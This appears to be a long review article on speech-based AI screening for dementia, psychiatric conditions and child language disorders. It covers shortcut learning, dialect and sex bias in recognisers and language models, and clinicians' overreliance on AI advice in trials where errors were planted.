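With children's speech, the risk that a model would detect the recording conditions instead of the disorder was only theoretical. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) showed that this had happened with the Pitt corpus. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.) A model trained only on the silences in the recordings identified the patients with 98.9 per cent accuracy, presumably from background noise. Another model, trained only on the participants' voices, was 83.1 per cent accurate when tested only on the interviewer's voice.

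Accuracy on the silences in a Mandarin collection was 57.3 per cent, little better than guessing. When Liu and colleagues reduced the noise in the Pitt recordings and evened out the volume, accuracy fell to 63.1 per cent on the silences and from 97.2 to 82 per cent on the full recordings.

Noise reduction may cause its own problems by distorting the speech. Sun and colleagues trained speech models on different versions of the Pitt recordings and tested them on the Lu corpus. The original, noisy version gave the best result, a macro F1 of 0.745, and the cleaned versions mostly did worse. But the Lu corpus has only 56 recordings, so a few speakers could change the ranking.

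Systems that use only transcripts avoid background noise, but they can still pick up differences in age or education. According to Sun and colleagues' figures for the full Pitt corpus, 118 of the 138 recordings from people aged 75 or over came from patients, so a program that labelled everyone in that age group as ill would be right for 86 per cent of those recordings. The two challenges corrected for age, but many other studies did not. *A systematic literature review of automatic Alzheimer's disease detection from speech* (Petti, Baker and Korhonen, 2020) examined 33 studies from 2013 to 2019 and found that age was often unbalanced.

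Explainable methods could help expose such shortcuts. The best known, SHAP, calculates how much each feature, such as the number of pauses, contributed to a prediction. Shankar, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline*, reviewed 13 studies that used such methods. The features that mattered most included pauses, speech rate, range of vocabulary and use of pronouns, which fits what clinicians know about Alzheimer's disease. But SHAP shows only which features a model relied on. A small vocabulary could reflect dementia or less schooling, and only five of the 13 studies reported education.

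The 13 studies had a median of 162 participants, and six used the ADReSS or ADReSSo recordings. Their areas under the curve (AUCs) ranged from 0.76 to 0.94. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Shankar and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports a proof of concept but not practical use.

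### What happens with new speakers

Lima, Capstick and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating spoken language as a biomarker for automated screening of cognitive impairment*, ran one of the more informative tests. They trained a conventional program on 100 features of the language in 166 ADReSSo recordings, then tested it unchanged on three groups:

| | ADReSSo test set | Lu corpus | Retirement homes |
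|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71 | 54 | 22 |
| AUC | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.654 |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 80% | 70% |
| Specificity | 83% | 74% | 53% |

The program did about as well on the Lu corpus as on its own test set, which is encouraging because the speakers were new. It did much worse in the retirement homes, where it wrongly flagged about half of the unimpaired residents. But only eight residents were unimpaired, and the residents differed from the earlier speakers in several ways at once. None had a dementia diagnosis, the impaired ones had milder difficulties, and eight of the 22 spoke Spanish, so GPT-4o had to translate their transcripts.

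Lu and colleagues used four collections of English or Mandarin speech from 663 people. They trained a classifier on embeddings from three collections, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this until each collection had served as the test set. The average AUC was 0.769, but individual results ranged from 0.520, which is close to chance, to 0.968. A clinic could not predict from the average how well the classifier would work for its own patients.

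The same researchers checked whether 70 individual markers, such as the share of pronouns or silence, differed between patients and controls in the same direction in all four collections. For 59 of them, the direction reversed in at least one collection, though the researchers counted any reversal, however small. A marker with no connection to dementia would point the same way in all four only one time in eight, so about 61 of 70 such markers would reverse. Many of the 59 may therefore be weak markers rather than strong ones that change direction.

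Speech rate shows how hard these markers are to use. Lu and colleagues found that patients in the Pitt corpus spoke faster than controls, but Taherinezhad and colleagues' figures, from a subset of the same corpus, suggest that patients spoke fewer words per minute. The result may depend on whether the calculation includes pauses. The share of pronouns was more consistent and was higher among patients in all four collections.

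### Psychosis and depression

For psychosis, researchers often measure semantic coherence, or how closely each sentence relates to the one before. A program makes an embedding for each sentence and compares neighbouring embeddings a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. An abrupt change of subject lowers the result, whether the change comes from an interruption or from the loosened connections that clinicians call thought disorder.

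*A Computational Approach to Analyzing Disrupted Language in Schizophrenia* (2025) sets out to examine both coherence, which it notes is among the most studied features of speech in schizophrenia, and surprisal, which it says has received little proper study. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which is unrelated to the dementia paper of the same name, combines coherence with pauses to assess thought disorder. It cites an earlier study whose title reports that automated coherence measures "fail to index thought disorder in individuals at risk for psychosis". Early detection would have to work in exactly this group. Measuring how disordered someone's speech is would also not be enough to diagnose schizophrenia. To support a diagnosis, a system would have to work on patients from clinics that supplied none of its training data.

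For depression, *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) trained models on one collection and tested them on others. Models trained on English collections, including the DAIC-WOZ depression interviews, mostly kept a weighted F1 above 0.7 to 0.8. Weighted F1 averages the scores for each label, weighted by how common the label is. If 70 per cent of the speakers in a test set were not depressed, a program that always answered "not depressed" would score 0.58, so the models probably learned something useful. But the reported range also covers Alzheimer's models, some of which used ADReSS and Pitt as if they were separate collections. Models trained on MODMA, a small depression dataset, did poorly on every other collection.

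### Telling one illness from another

Most of these studies compare patients with healthy volunteers. A memory clinic sees people who already have a problem, and it has to work out whether the cause is Alzheimer's disease, another kind of dementia, depression or something else.

Wang, Rezaii and colleagues tested how well models detect impairment and distinguish between types of it, using recordings from LEADS, a study of early-onset Alzheimer's disease with more than 300 participants. In earlier work that they cite, a text model had an AUC of 0.988 for separating impaired people from healthy ones, but 0.904 for telling different impairments apart. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, its AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.83 for detecting impairment but fell from 0.72 to 0.54 for telling impairments apart. The results varied widely between test groups, but they suggest that a model can get better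 at detecting impairment without getting better at identifying the cause.

*Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?* (2026) found a similar problem with Parkinson's disease. Its models could partly separate patients from healthy people but could not distinguish Parkinson's disease from dementia. The researchers concluded that the models had mainly learned to recognise departures from healthy speech.

Mild impairment makes the task harder too. Cui and colleagues' fine-tuned model, Kimi-Audio, was 89 per cent accurate on ADReSS, where everyone is either a patient or a healthy control. They also trained and tested it on recordings of 166 people from two Beijing hospitals, this time to classify them as normal, mildly impaired or impaired at dementia level. Its accuracy was 51 to 64 per cent, depending on the speaking task, and was highest when people talked about their own lives. The correct classifications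 were based on cognitive screening scores, so a perfect result would only have matched those tests.

The diagnoses in the standard collections are also imprecise. Lima and colleagues point out that nobody confirmed the ADReSSo diagnoses with brain scans or spinal fluid, so some of the patients probably have other dementias. Sun and colleagues treat all 27 patients in the Lu corpus as having Alzheimer's disease, but *Design of an artificial intelligence model to screen spontaneous speech* lists only 16 with that diagnosis and 11 with others. Wiechmann, Kerz and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSF-validated Alzheimer's disease from spontaneous speech in German*, used spinal fluid to confirm the disease and note that few speech studies have used biologically confirmed diagnoses.

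### Monitoring and triage

Speech analysis might still be useful for deciding whom to assess first, or for monitoring someone over time. Recording a minute of speech is cheap, and people can do it at home.

For triage, Lima and colleagues divided their program's scores into green (low risk), amber (uncertain) and red (high risk). Counting only green and red results improved specificity by 13 per cent on the ADReSSo test set, but in a real clinic someone would still have to assess the people in the amber group. A proper trial would follow everyone who came for assessment and report how many fell into each group and how many in the green group turned out to be ill. It would also compare the program with a short cognitive test, which is cheap as well, and use a realistic mix of patients, because a larger share of positive results are false when few people have the disease.

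Monitoring has an advantage over diagnosis because it compares people with themselves. Schooling and accent matter less if they affect every recording in the same way. What matters instead is how much the score varies when the person has not changed. If repeated recordings of a stable person have a standard deviation of s, two recordings have to differ by more than

1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.8s

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For example, if a program estimated MMSE scores from speech and s were 2 points, only a change of about 5.5 points or more would stand out. Lima and colleagues' program had an average error of 3.7 points when estimating the MMSE, but that figure comes from comparing different people. It does not tell us s, which requires repeated recordings of the same people.

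*Towards a speech-based digital biomarker for cognitive impairment* uses speech to predict scores on cognitive tests. It checks the predictions in Alzheimer's disease by testing whether they are lower for the 78 patients in ADReSS than for the 78 controls. A difference between the groups would support this approach, but it cannot show that a falling score means a particular person is getting worse. To show that, researchers would have to record the same people for months or years with the same equipment and compare changes in their predicted scores with an independent assessment. They would also have to allow for practice, because someone who describes the same picture every month may get better at it even as their memory declines.

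## Does the analysis work equally well for all speakers?

The accuracy figures so far are averages over everyone in the test set. Results may be much worse for people who speak another dialect or language, partly because a clinician or model can mistake a language difference for a disorder. A difference is a pattern that is regular in the speaker's community but looks like an error by the rules of standard English. A disorder is difficulty in learning or using the language of that community.

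### Difference and disorder

A scorer who expects standard English would mark "is" as missing when the child in the earlier example says "Doggie running", but the sentence is grammatical in African American English. Mojarad and Tang (2026) explain in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* that speakers can leave out "is" or "are" only where standard English allows a contraction. Standard English allows "she's happy", so the dialect allows "she happy". Standard English does not allow "I know how happy she's", so speakers of the dialect keep the "is" in "I know how happy she is". They also keep "was" and "were", so the dialect would not explain why a child often left out "was", and the clinician would have a reason to look further.

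Pronunciation can also look like a grammatical error. Speakers of African American English often drop the second of two consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" becomes "tes'". The same process can turn "walked" into "walk", so someone who says "Yesterday I walk to school" may be using the past tense without pronouncing its ending. Because the ending is dropped more often before a consonant, a clinician could check whether it returns before a vowel, as in "walked away". Speakers of other varieties of English, including the standard one, also drop these consonants.

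Suppose a girl who speaks Spanish at home says of a frog in a picture, "Is hiding in the árbol." She leaves out "it", which English requires but Spanish does not, and uses the Spanish word for "tree". Both are normal in a bilingual child. In a poster at SRCLD (2026), a symposium on child language disorders, Abbygail Crandall warns that norms from monolingual children can make such mixing look like a deficit.

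Misreading a child's speech can lead to a diagnosis and therapy for a child who has no disorder but speaks a dialect. It can also leave a child with a disorder without help, because the clinician attributes every unusual feature to dialect or bilingualism. Brodine and Sierra Enemisica, in *The Promise of Automatic Speech Recognition for Improving Early Identification*, attribute the higher risk for bilingual children to a shortage of bilingual clinicians and valid tests. Samples in both languages help because a disorder affects both, while weakness in only one may reflect less practice. A model given only the English transcript cannot make that comparison.

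### Boys and girls

In the Stanford benchmark, nearly every model distinguished disordered from typical speech better in boys than in girls. Patel and colleagues suggest that the training data contained more disordered speech from boys, who more often have lasting speech disorders. But their detailed results point to a simpler explanation: the test set also contained more disordered speech from boys.

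When Gemini 2.0 Flash only transcribed the recordings and a program compared the result with the target words, accuracy was 26 per cent for girls and 56 per cent for boys. The macro F1 scores again match those of a model that flags every child. If so, about 26 per cent of the girls' recordings and 56 per cent of the boys' were disordered, and the models' accuracy when asked directly for a diagnosis looks like this:

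| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| A program that flags everyone | 26% | 56% |
| A program that flags no one | 74% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30% | 56% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 30% | 56% |

A program that flags every child seems to favour boys by 30 points, and one that flags no one seems to favour girls by the same amount, even though neither analyses speech. Gemini transcribed girls and boys about equally badly, with word error rates of 0.96 and 0.97. Six of the seven systems with separate figures for girls and boys were better at identifying symptoms in girls. These results do not prove that the models treat the sexes equally. Researchers would have to compare false alarms among girls and boys without disorders, and missed cases among girls and boys with them.

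Fürst and colleagues tried to remove the gap by electronically raising or lowering the pitch of some training recordings. If most of the higher voices in the training set have typical speech, a model may learn to treat a high voice as a sign of typical speech, and shifting the pitch weakens that link. Their best model, WavLM-large, then had a macro F1 of 0.961 for girls and 0.949 for boys, which is not a meaningful difference with only 53 children in the test set. A smaller model, wav2vec2-base, still did slightly better on boys (0.798, against 0.764 for girls).

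It is unclear whether pitch-shifting was responsible, because Fürst and colleagues did not report results for the same models trained without it. When identifying the type of disorder, WavLM-large now did much better on girls (0.825) than on boys (0.662). A method that corrects a gap between girls and boys on one task may therefore leave the opposite gap on another.

### Languages other than English

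In a tonal language, pitch distinguishes one word from another. The Mandarin syllable "ma", for example, can mean "mother" or "horse", depending on its tone. Patel and colleagues tested seven systems on recordings of children with typical speech who spoke Cantonese or Taiwanese, both tonal languages. No system correctly classified more than 3 per cent of the Cantonese recordings or 11 per cent of the Taiwanese ones as typical.

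Patel and colleagues suspect that the models mistook tones for signs of a disorder. That may be part of the explanation, but the same systems scored only 0 to 33 per cent on Spanish, which is not tonal. The Spanish-speaking children seem to have been typical, because the transcript-comparison method, which flags nearly everyone, scored 0 on them. Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have flagged nearly every child in English too, and a model that does this will fail on typical children in any language.

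Tone may also carry useful evidence. Song and Rashed Ahmed (2026), in *Tonal Salience in Cognitive Decline*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to detect mild cognitive impairment from 507 picture descriptions in Chinese or English. They averaged its accuracy for impaired and unimpaired speakers, so that guessing would give 50 per cent. To test the role of tone, they flattened the pitch of each recording to its average.

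| What the model received | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 50.0% | 60.4% |
| Recording | 60.4% | 58.7% |
| Recording, plus two examples | 67.8% | 61.4% |
| The same with flattened pitch | 61.9% | 64.4% |

Song and Rashed Ahmed conclude that impairment affects the production of tones, and that screening in tonal languages should use recordings rather than transcripts. There are other possible explanations. The Chinese and English speakers described different pictures, and the transcripts were the uncorrected output of a small version of Whisper, which may have transcribed Chinese poorly. Flattening the pitch also makes Chinese words harder to recognise, so the model may have failed to identify what people were saying.

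Clinicians have reason to care about tone. In *Speaking in Tones*, Tee, Allen and Gorno Tempini (2025) found that different subtypes of primary progressive aphasia, a dementia that first affects language, impair tone in different ways. They question whether diagnostic methods based largely on European languages suit Chinese speakers.

The evidence for Spanish is thin. Brodine and Sierra Enemisica's team scored 190 recordings of Spanish–English bilingual children aged five to seven on a Spanish screening test, which covers features such as articles and the subjunctive. They then had a speech recogniser transcribe the recordings and a program score them. Preliminary results showed no significant difference between the two sets of scores. That is promising, but the sets could have the same average and still disagree about individual children. The result also may not carry over to free speech,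 which is less predictable than answers on a screening test.

Speech Pathology Australia links to a 2024 American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) convention poster on ChatGPT and Spanish language samples. The results do not seem to have been published as a full paper, so they cannot yet support using ChatGPT on a Spanish-speaking child's sample.

Many other languages lack even the data for a test. *Speech Recognition for Automatically Assessing Afrikaans and isiXhosa Preschool Oral Narratives* (2025) was limited to five minutes of transcribed stories from children of the right age. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that some services do not support Wolof, Igbo or Haitian Creole. Such a service produces no transcript for these speakers, so its published error rates do not include them.

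### Dialect and speech recognition

In a well-known test from 2020, five commercial recognisers had an average word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for White speakers, as *TRIDENT* (2025) recounts. Recognisers have improved a great deal since then, but the gap remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) includes these word error rates:

| Recogniser | White speakers | Black speakers | Ratio |
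|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 1.6 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 1.1 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4.9% | 11.7% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 3.0 |

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B makes three times as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers, but it is still the most accurate of the four recognisers for both groups. A clinic that chose Whisper because it has the smallest gap would get slightly worse transcripts for its Black patients. The gap still matters, because clinicians who compare patients with one another or with shared norms need errors to be similar across groups.

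A newer speech recogniser can also make more errors for some speakers. Replacing Whisper-medium with Whisper-large-v3 reduced the error rate for American accents from 8.8 to 7.5 per cent but raised it for Indian accents from 13.2 to 19.0 per cent. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2026 evaluation of 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025, which found that the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking.

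One study tested which dialect features cause speech recognition errors by running 10,036 utterances from African American speakers through five recognisers. Error rates were higher when the speaker had left out "is" or "are", whereas simplified consonants mostly affected only the word that contained them. Larger or better-trained versions of the recognisers made fewer errors overall, but the effect of each feature did not consistently shrink.

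Transcription errors are especially a problem for clinicians when a speaker leaves out "is". If the recogniser inserts the word, the clinician cannot judge whether the omission follows the dialect's rule.

Training on local speech can greatly reduce transcription errors. According to *TRIDENT*, Whisper Large had a word error rate of 89 per cent on Jamaican Patois, and researchers cut this to 30 per cent by fine-tuning a smaller version on Patois recordings. An error rate of 30 per cent is still too high for measuring grammar.

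### How language models treat dialect

A language model may analyze a dialect in a biased way even when the transcript is accurate. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on tweets in African American English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room", although the second matches the dialect. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" produced the strongest preference for standard English.

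The researchers also had the models label each tweet and its standard English translation as positive, negative or neutral. The two labels differed for 15 to 53 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model. Translation problems could explain some of these differences. But for Gemma-3, the most consistent model, the share fell only from 15 to 13 per cent when the researchers used only examples where such problems were less likely.

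Dialect differences could distort the surprisal measures that researchers use to look for dementia and psychosis. If a model assigns "Imma" a lower probability than "I'm going to", a healthy person who says "Imma" may get a higher surprisal score. A program trained mainly on standard English might then classify it as a sign of illness. The study used tweets and did not test for this effect, so its size in clinical samples is unknown.

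Dialect can also affect a model's judgement of the speaker. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made fairly positive statements about African Americans when the prompt named their race, but negative ones when only the dialect suggested it. In a newer study, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), ten models still linked text in African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than the same content in standard American English. The adjectives concerned housing, not health, but the results suggest that removing a patient's race from the prompt would not prevent bias in a drafted interpretation, because the transcript would still reveal the dialect.

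### What a local check should contain

An average hides such gaps when the affected group is small. Suppose a clinic tests a classifier on 1,000 children without a disorder, 100 of whom speak African American English. The classifier wrongly flags 30 per cent of these 100 children and 5 per cent of the other 900. Overall, it correctly clears 92.5 per cent of the children, but 30 of its 75 false alarms are among the 100 who speak African American English.

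Before a clinic relies on a published score, it has to know the dialect, home language, age and sex of the people in the test set. If the developers did not report these, the clinic cannot tell whether the score applies to its own patients. The test set also needs enough people from each group. If a model is right about 18 of 20 children in a group, its true accuracy for that group could be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent, whereas 180 of 200 would narrow the range to about 85 to 93 per cent. Few clinics see enough children from a small language community to measure the model's accuracy for that group on their own, so they would have to pool their samples.

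Separate accuracy figures for each group are not enough, as the results for boys and girls show. The check should count false alarms and missed cases separately and, for transcripts, errors in clinically important features, such as the recogniser inserting an "is" or "-s" that the speaker left out. Combinations of characteristics, such as sex and language, also matter. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026), which tested models that recognise emotion in speech, found that a model could have a smaller gap between the sexes in one language and a larger one in another.

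The people who supply the correct answers must know the speaker's dialect or language. If a rater marks every "she happy" as an error, even when the speaker's dialect allows it, a model that does the same will be scored as correct.

The comparison norms have to fit the speaker too. Crandall's poster describes an attempt to build a suitable baseline from the story retellings of 90 Spanish–English bilingual children in southern Arizona. The sample has 30 children in each grade, well short of the usual standard of 100 per age group. *The Use of Language Sample Analysis to Differentiate Developmental Language Disorder* (Ortiz, Nolasco and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that used speech samples to tell disorder from typical language in bilingual children, and can help clinicians choose which measures to use. Where no suitable norms exist, a clinician can still compare the child with siblings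 or classmates who speak the same way, and ask the family whether the child's speech seems unusual.

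## Do clinicians trust the output too much?

A model's mistake harms a patient only if someone acts on it. The usual safeguard is oversight by a qualified person who can correct or reject the output and is responsible for the result. This works only if that person notices the mistakes. Experiments with doctors and medical students suggest that they miss many of them, and sometimes do worse with a faulty system than they would alone. Clinicians also ignore advice that would have helped. None of these experiments involved speech-language pathologists, and the evidence about them comes mostly from surveys.

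### Following the machine's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking and judging for oneself. It can lead to an error of commission, which means acting on wrong advice, or an error of omission, which means missing something the machine did not flag. Suppose a clinician uses a program to find grammatical errors in a child's transcript. The clinician makes an error of commission if the program wrongly marks "hurt" in "Yesterday he hurt his knee" as missing an ending and the clinician counts it as an error. The clinician makes an error of omission if the program does not mark the missing -s in "He want cookies" and the clinician misses it by reading only the marked words.

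Radiology has some of the clearest evidence on commission. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists rated these shares of the mammograms correctly:

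| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy would probably be smaller in a hospital. In the study, the AI system was fictitious and no patient's care depended on the ratings, and Sánchez points out that real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40.

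Clinicians have also followed wrong advice with real patients, though less often. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of heart tracings that a program had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in a tenth of cases.

On errors of omission, Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39 per cent, compared with 71 per cent when they read the same cases unaided. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. But because it compared the same readers with and without AI, it is good evidence that an AI's failure to flag something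 can make people less likely to find it.

In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, doctors received the same wrong advice but were told that it came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Overreliance may therefore have more to do with how people take advice when they are unsure than with any special trust in computers.

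The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that time pressure and high workload make automation bias more likely, and that clinicians may become less vigilant if a system is rarely wrong. A more accurate program can therefore leave as many errors in the final record as a less accurate one. Suppose a program makes 20 errors in 1,000 labels and the clinician catches 15, leaving 5. A better version makes 8, but the clinician has stopped looking closely and catches 2, leaving 6.

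### A trial with errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

The most relevant experiment on language models is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically, so they should have been harder to mislead than most doctors.

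Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive the recommendations unaltered and 22 to receive recommendations with clinically significant errors deliberately added for three of the six cases.

The trial's registered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), sets out the scoring. For each case, doctors named three possible diagnoses, with the findings for and against each. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Partly correct answers earned partial credit. Three other doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

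| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy (whole answer) | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Both differences were statistically significant, but their exact size is uncertain because each group had only 22 doctors. The adjusted differences are somewhat larger than simple subtraction gives because they come from a statistical model.

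The main result, a gap of 14.0 points, is an average over all six cases, although only three contained planted errors. If the errors affected only those three, the gap there was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on those who didn't, the gap among those who did was about 14.0 / 0.7 = 20 points across all six cases, or 40 points on the three with errors. These calculations are rough, but they show that the 14-point gap could considerably understate the effect on a doctor who reads a wrong recommendation.

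Part of the gap may instead come from too little trust, if doctors who noticed an error then ignored ChatGPT's good advice on the unaltered cases. Telling the two explanations apart would take separate scores for the altered and unaltered cases, not just the pooled score.

The figures for the top diagnosis give some idea of how often the errors changed a doctor's conclusion. Each group diagnosed 22 × 6 = 132 cases. The doctors with error-free advice got about 119 right and the others about 100, a difference of 19. The second group's advice contained planted errors in 66 cases. Even if all 19 additional wrong answers came from those cases, the errors turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one in fewer than a third of them. In the rest, the doctors did not look at the advice, were not persuaded by it, or would have been wrong anyway.

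### Harm or lost help?

Qazi and colleagues compared wrong advice with correct advice, but not with no advice. The doctors who received errors were at a disadvantage for two reasons: they were exposed to misleading information, and they missed out on help that the others had. In terms of scores,

correct advice − wrong advice = (correct advice − no advice) + (no advice − wrong advice)

The first bracket is lost help and the second is harm. The trial measured only their sum.

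How much of the 28-point gap on the altered cases was harm depends on how much correct advice helps. An earlier randomised trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), gave half of 50 American doctors access to GPT-4. These doctors scored 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those with conventional resources only. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95 per cent confidence interval −4 to 8). If correct advice helped the doctors in Pakistan as little, nearly all of the gap would be harm. If it helped them by 8 points, the top of the interval, harm would still account for 20 of the 28 points.

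But the doctors in Goh and colleagues' study had not taken a 20-hour course. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models help doctors more when they have had training in AI. If correct advice raised the trained doctors' scores by 20 points, only 8 of the 28 points would be harm. A third group working without ChatGPT would have shown how much of the difference was harm.

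A clinic choosing between two AI systems loses the full 28 points whenever the worse system makes an error that the better one avoids. But a clinic deciding whether to use AI at all needs to know whether its clinicians would do worse than they do now, which depends only on the harm from wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues' table does not isolate that harm either, because it compares wrong suggestions with correct ones. The eye-tracking study does, because its readers also worked without AI.

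The trial also cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It shows only that 20 hours of training did not prevent the problem. Doctors' susceptibility seems changeable, though. In a later trial with ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, warning doctors when a recommendation might be unreliable raised scores by 7.6 points.

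Studies that plant errors also don't measure how often a model makes such errors by itself. If a model gave seriously wrong advice for 5 of every 100 patients and, as in the calculation above, 29 per cent of that advice led doctors to get a diagnosis wrong that they would otherwise have got right, it would cause about 1.5 extra wrong diagnoses per 100 patients. Whether the model does more harm than good depends on how many wrong diagnoses its correct advice prevents.

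### Students and novices

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. They then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, used an AI chatbot and ranked the diagnoses again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94.

The chatbot therefore appears to have helped more students than it harmed, although two got worse for every five who improved. When the students rated how much the AI had influenced them, those who improved and those who got worse both gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy did not change. They could tell that the AI had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had helped.

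No group reconsidered the case without AI, so some students might have changed their rankings anyway. The lack of such a group also affects the finding that the weakest students gained most, because people who do badly on a first attempt partly through bad luck tend to do better on a second, even without AI.

Speech-language pathology has no comparable experiment, but researchers have rated the kind of answer that a student might have to judge. For *ChatGPT Responses to Questions About Clinical Decision Making* (2025), Ramachandra, Dew and colleagues had nine university researchers write 162 questions on communication disorders, put them to the free version of ChatGPT-3.5 and rate the answers. The median accuracy rating was 5 out of 6, or "nearly all correct", but only 46 per cent of the answers were rated fully correct and 54 per cent comprehensive.

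An answer that is nearly all correct may be riskier for a student than one that is plainly wrong, because the correct parts make the errors more believable. Ramachandra and colleagues warn that students and inexperienced clinicians may miss inaccuracies. This is plausible and fits the radiologists' results, but no students took part in the study. The researchers also say that clinicians cannot rely on ChatGPT, especially for complex questions, but advanced questions did not get significantly worse ratings than basic ones. ChatGPT-3.5 is now very old, so the accuracy figures don't apply to current models.

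Mytsyk and Suchikova (2025), in *Stench of Errors or the Shine of Potential*, describe cases of overreliance (acting on wrong output that one could have rejected) among student speech-language pathologists using ChatGPT. They draw the cases from their own teaching in Ukraine and argue that courses should teach students to question the output. The paper shows that overreliance occurs among these students, but it is a review with illustrative examples, so it cannot show how common overreliance is or whether the students would have done better without ChatGPT.

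### What speech-language pathologists report

In surveys, speech-language pathologists seem fairly cautious about using AI for assessment. Austin, Benas and colleagues (2025) surveyed 60 clinicians and 47 students for *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and ChatGPT by Speech-Language Pathologists and Students*. Respondents thought AI tools were helpful but used them mostly for administrative tasks and seldom for clinical work.

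Use may have grown since then. *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Ethical Considerations Among Speech-Language Pathologists in 2025*, a survey of 227 clinicians in Ohio, found that they often used AI in practice for a wide range of tasks. Those who limited or avoided it cited accuracy and ethics, among other reasons. Respondents were evenly split on whether AI could produce work similar to an average clinician's. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so comparing them gives only weak evidence of a trend.

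People who use AI often may still not trust it to assess patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Speech–Language Pathology Practice and Education* (Altaib, Alhaidar and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 122 people in Saudi Arabia: 75 students, 16 interns and 31 practising clinicians. Nearly all had used ChatGPT, and 77 per cent used it at least three times a week. Yet only 37 per cent said they were likely to use AI to evaluate clients, compared with 58 per cent for lesson planning. Asked whether AI could analyse scores from language assessments, about a third answered "probably" or "definitely", but the most common answer was "might or might not".

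The respondents were mostly young and had received the survey through social media and personal contacts, which probably favoured people who already used AI. Even so, they were unsure about the task that matters most here. Of the 13 who added substantive comments, five were worried about relying on AI too much, and four of those were students.

Clinicians in German-speaking countries had a different main worry, which was losing the human factor in assessment and therapy. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Speech and Language Therapy* (2026), 65 per cent of 587 respondents were open-minded about AI, and 41 per cent raised this concern. Someone who worries about this may well keep AI away from patients, but won't necessarily check its output more carefully.

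One survey result does suggest that some clinicians are overconfident in their ability to catch AI mistakes. Clancy, Pletcher and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptance and Use of Generative AI in Clinical Rehabilitation*, surveyed 264 American rehabilitation professionals, including 110 who used generative AI at work. Of these users, 84 per cent said that they could recognise inaccurate output most or all of the time, although fewer than half thought that the output was accurate that often. 92 per cent considered themselves fully responsible for the accuracy of what they used.

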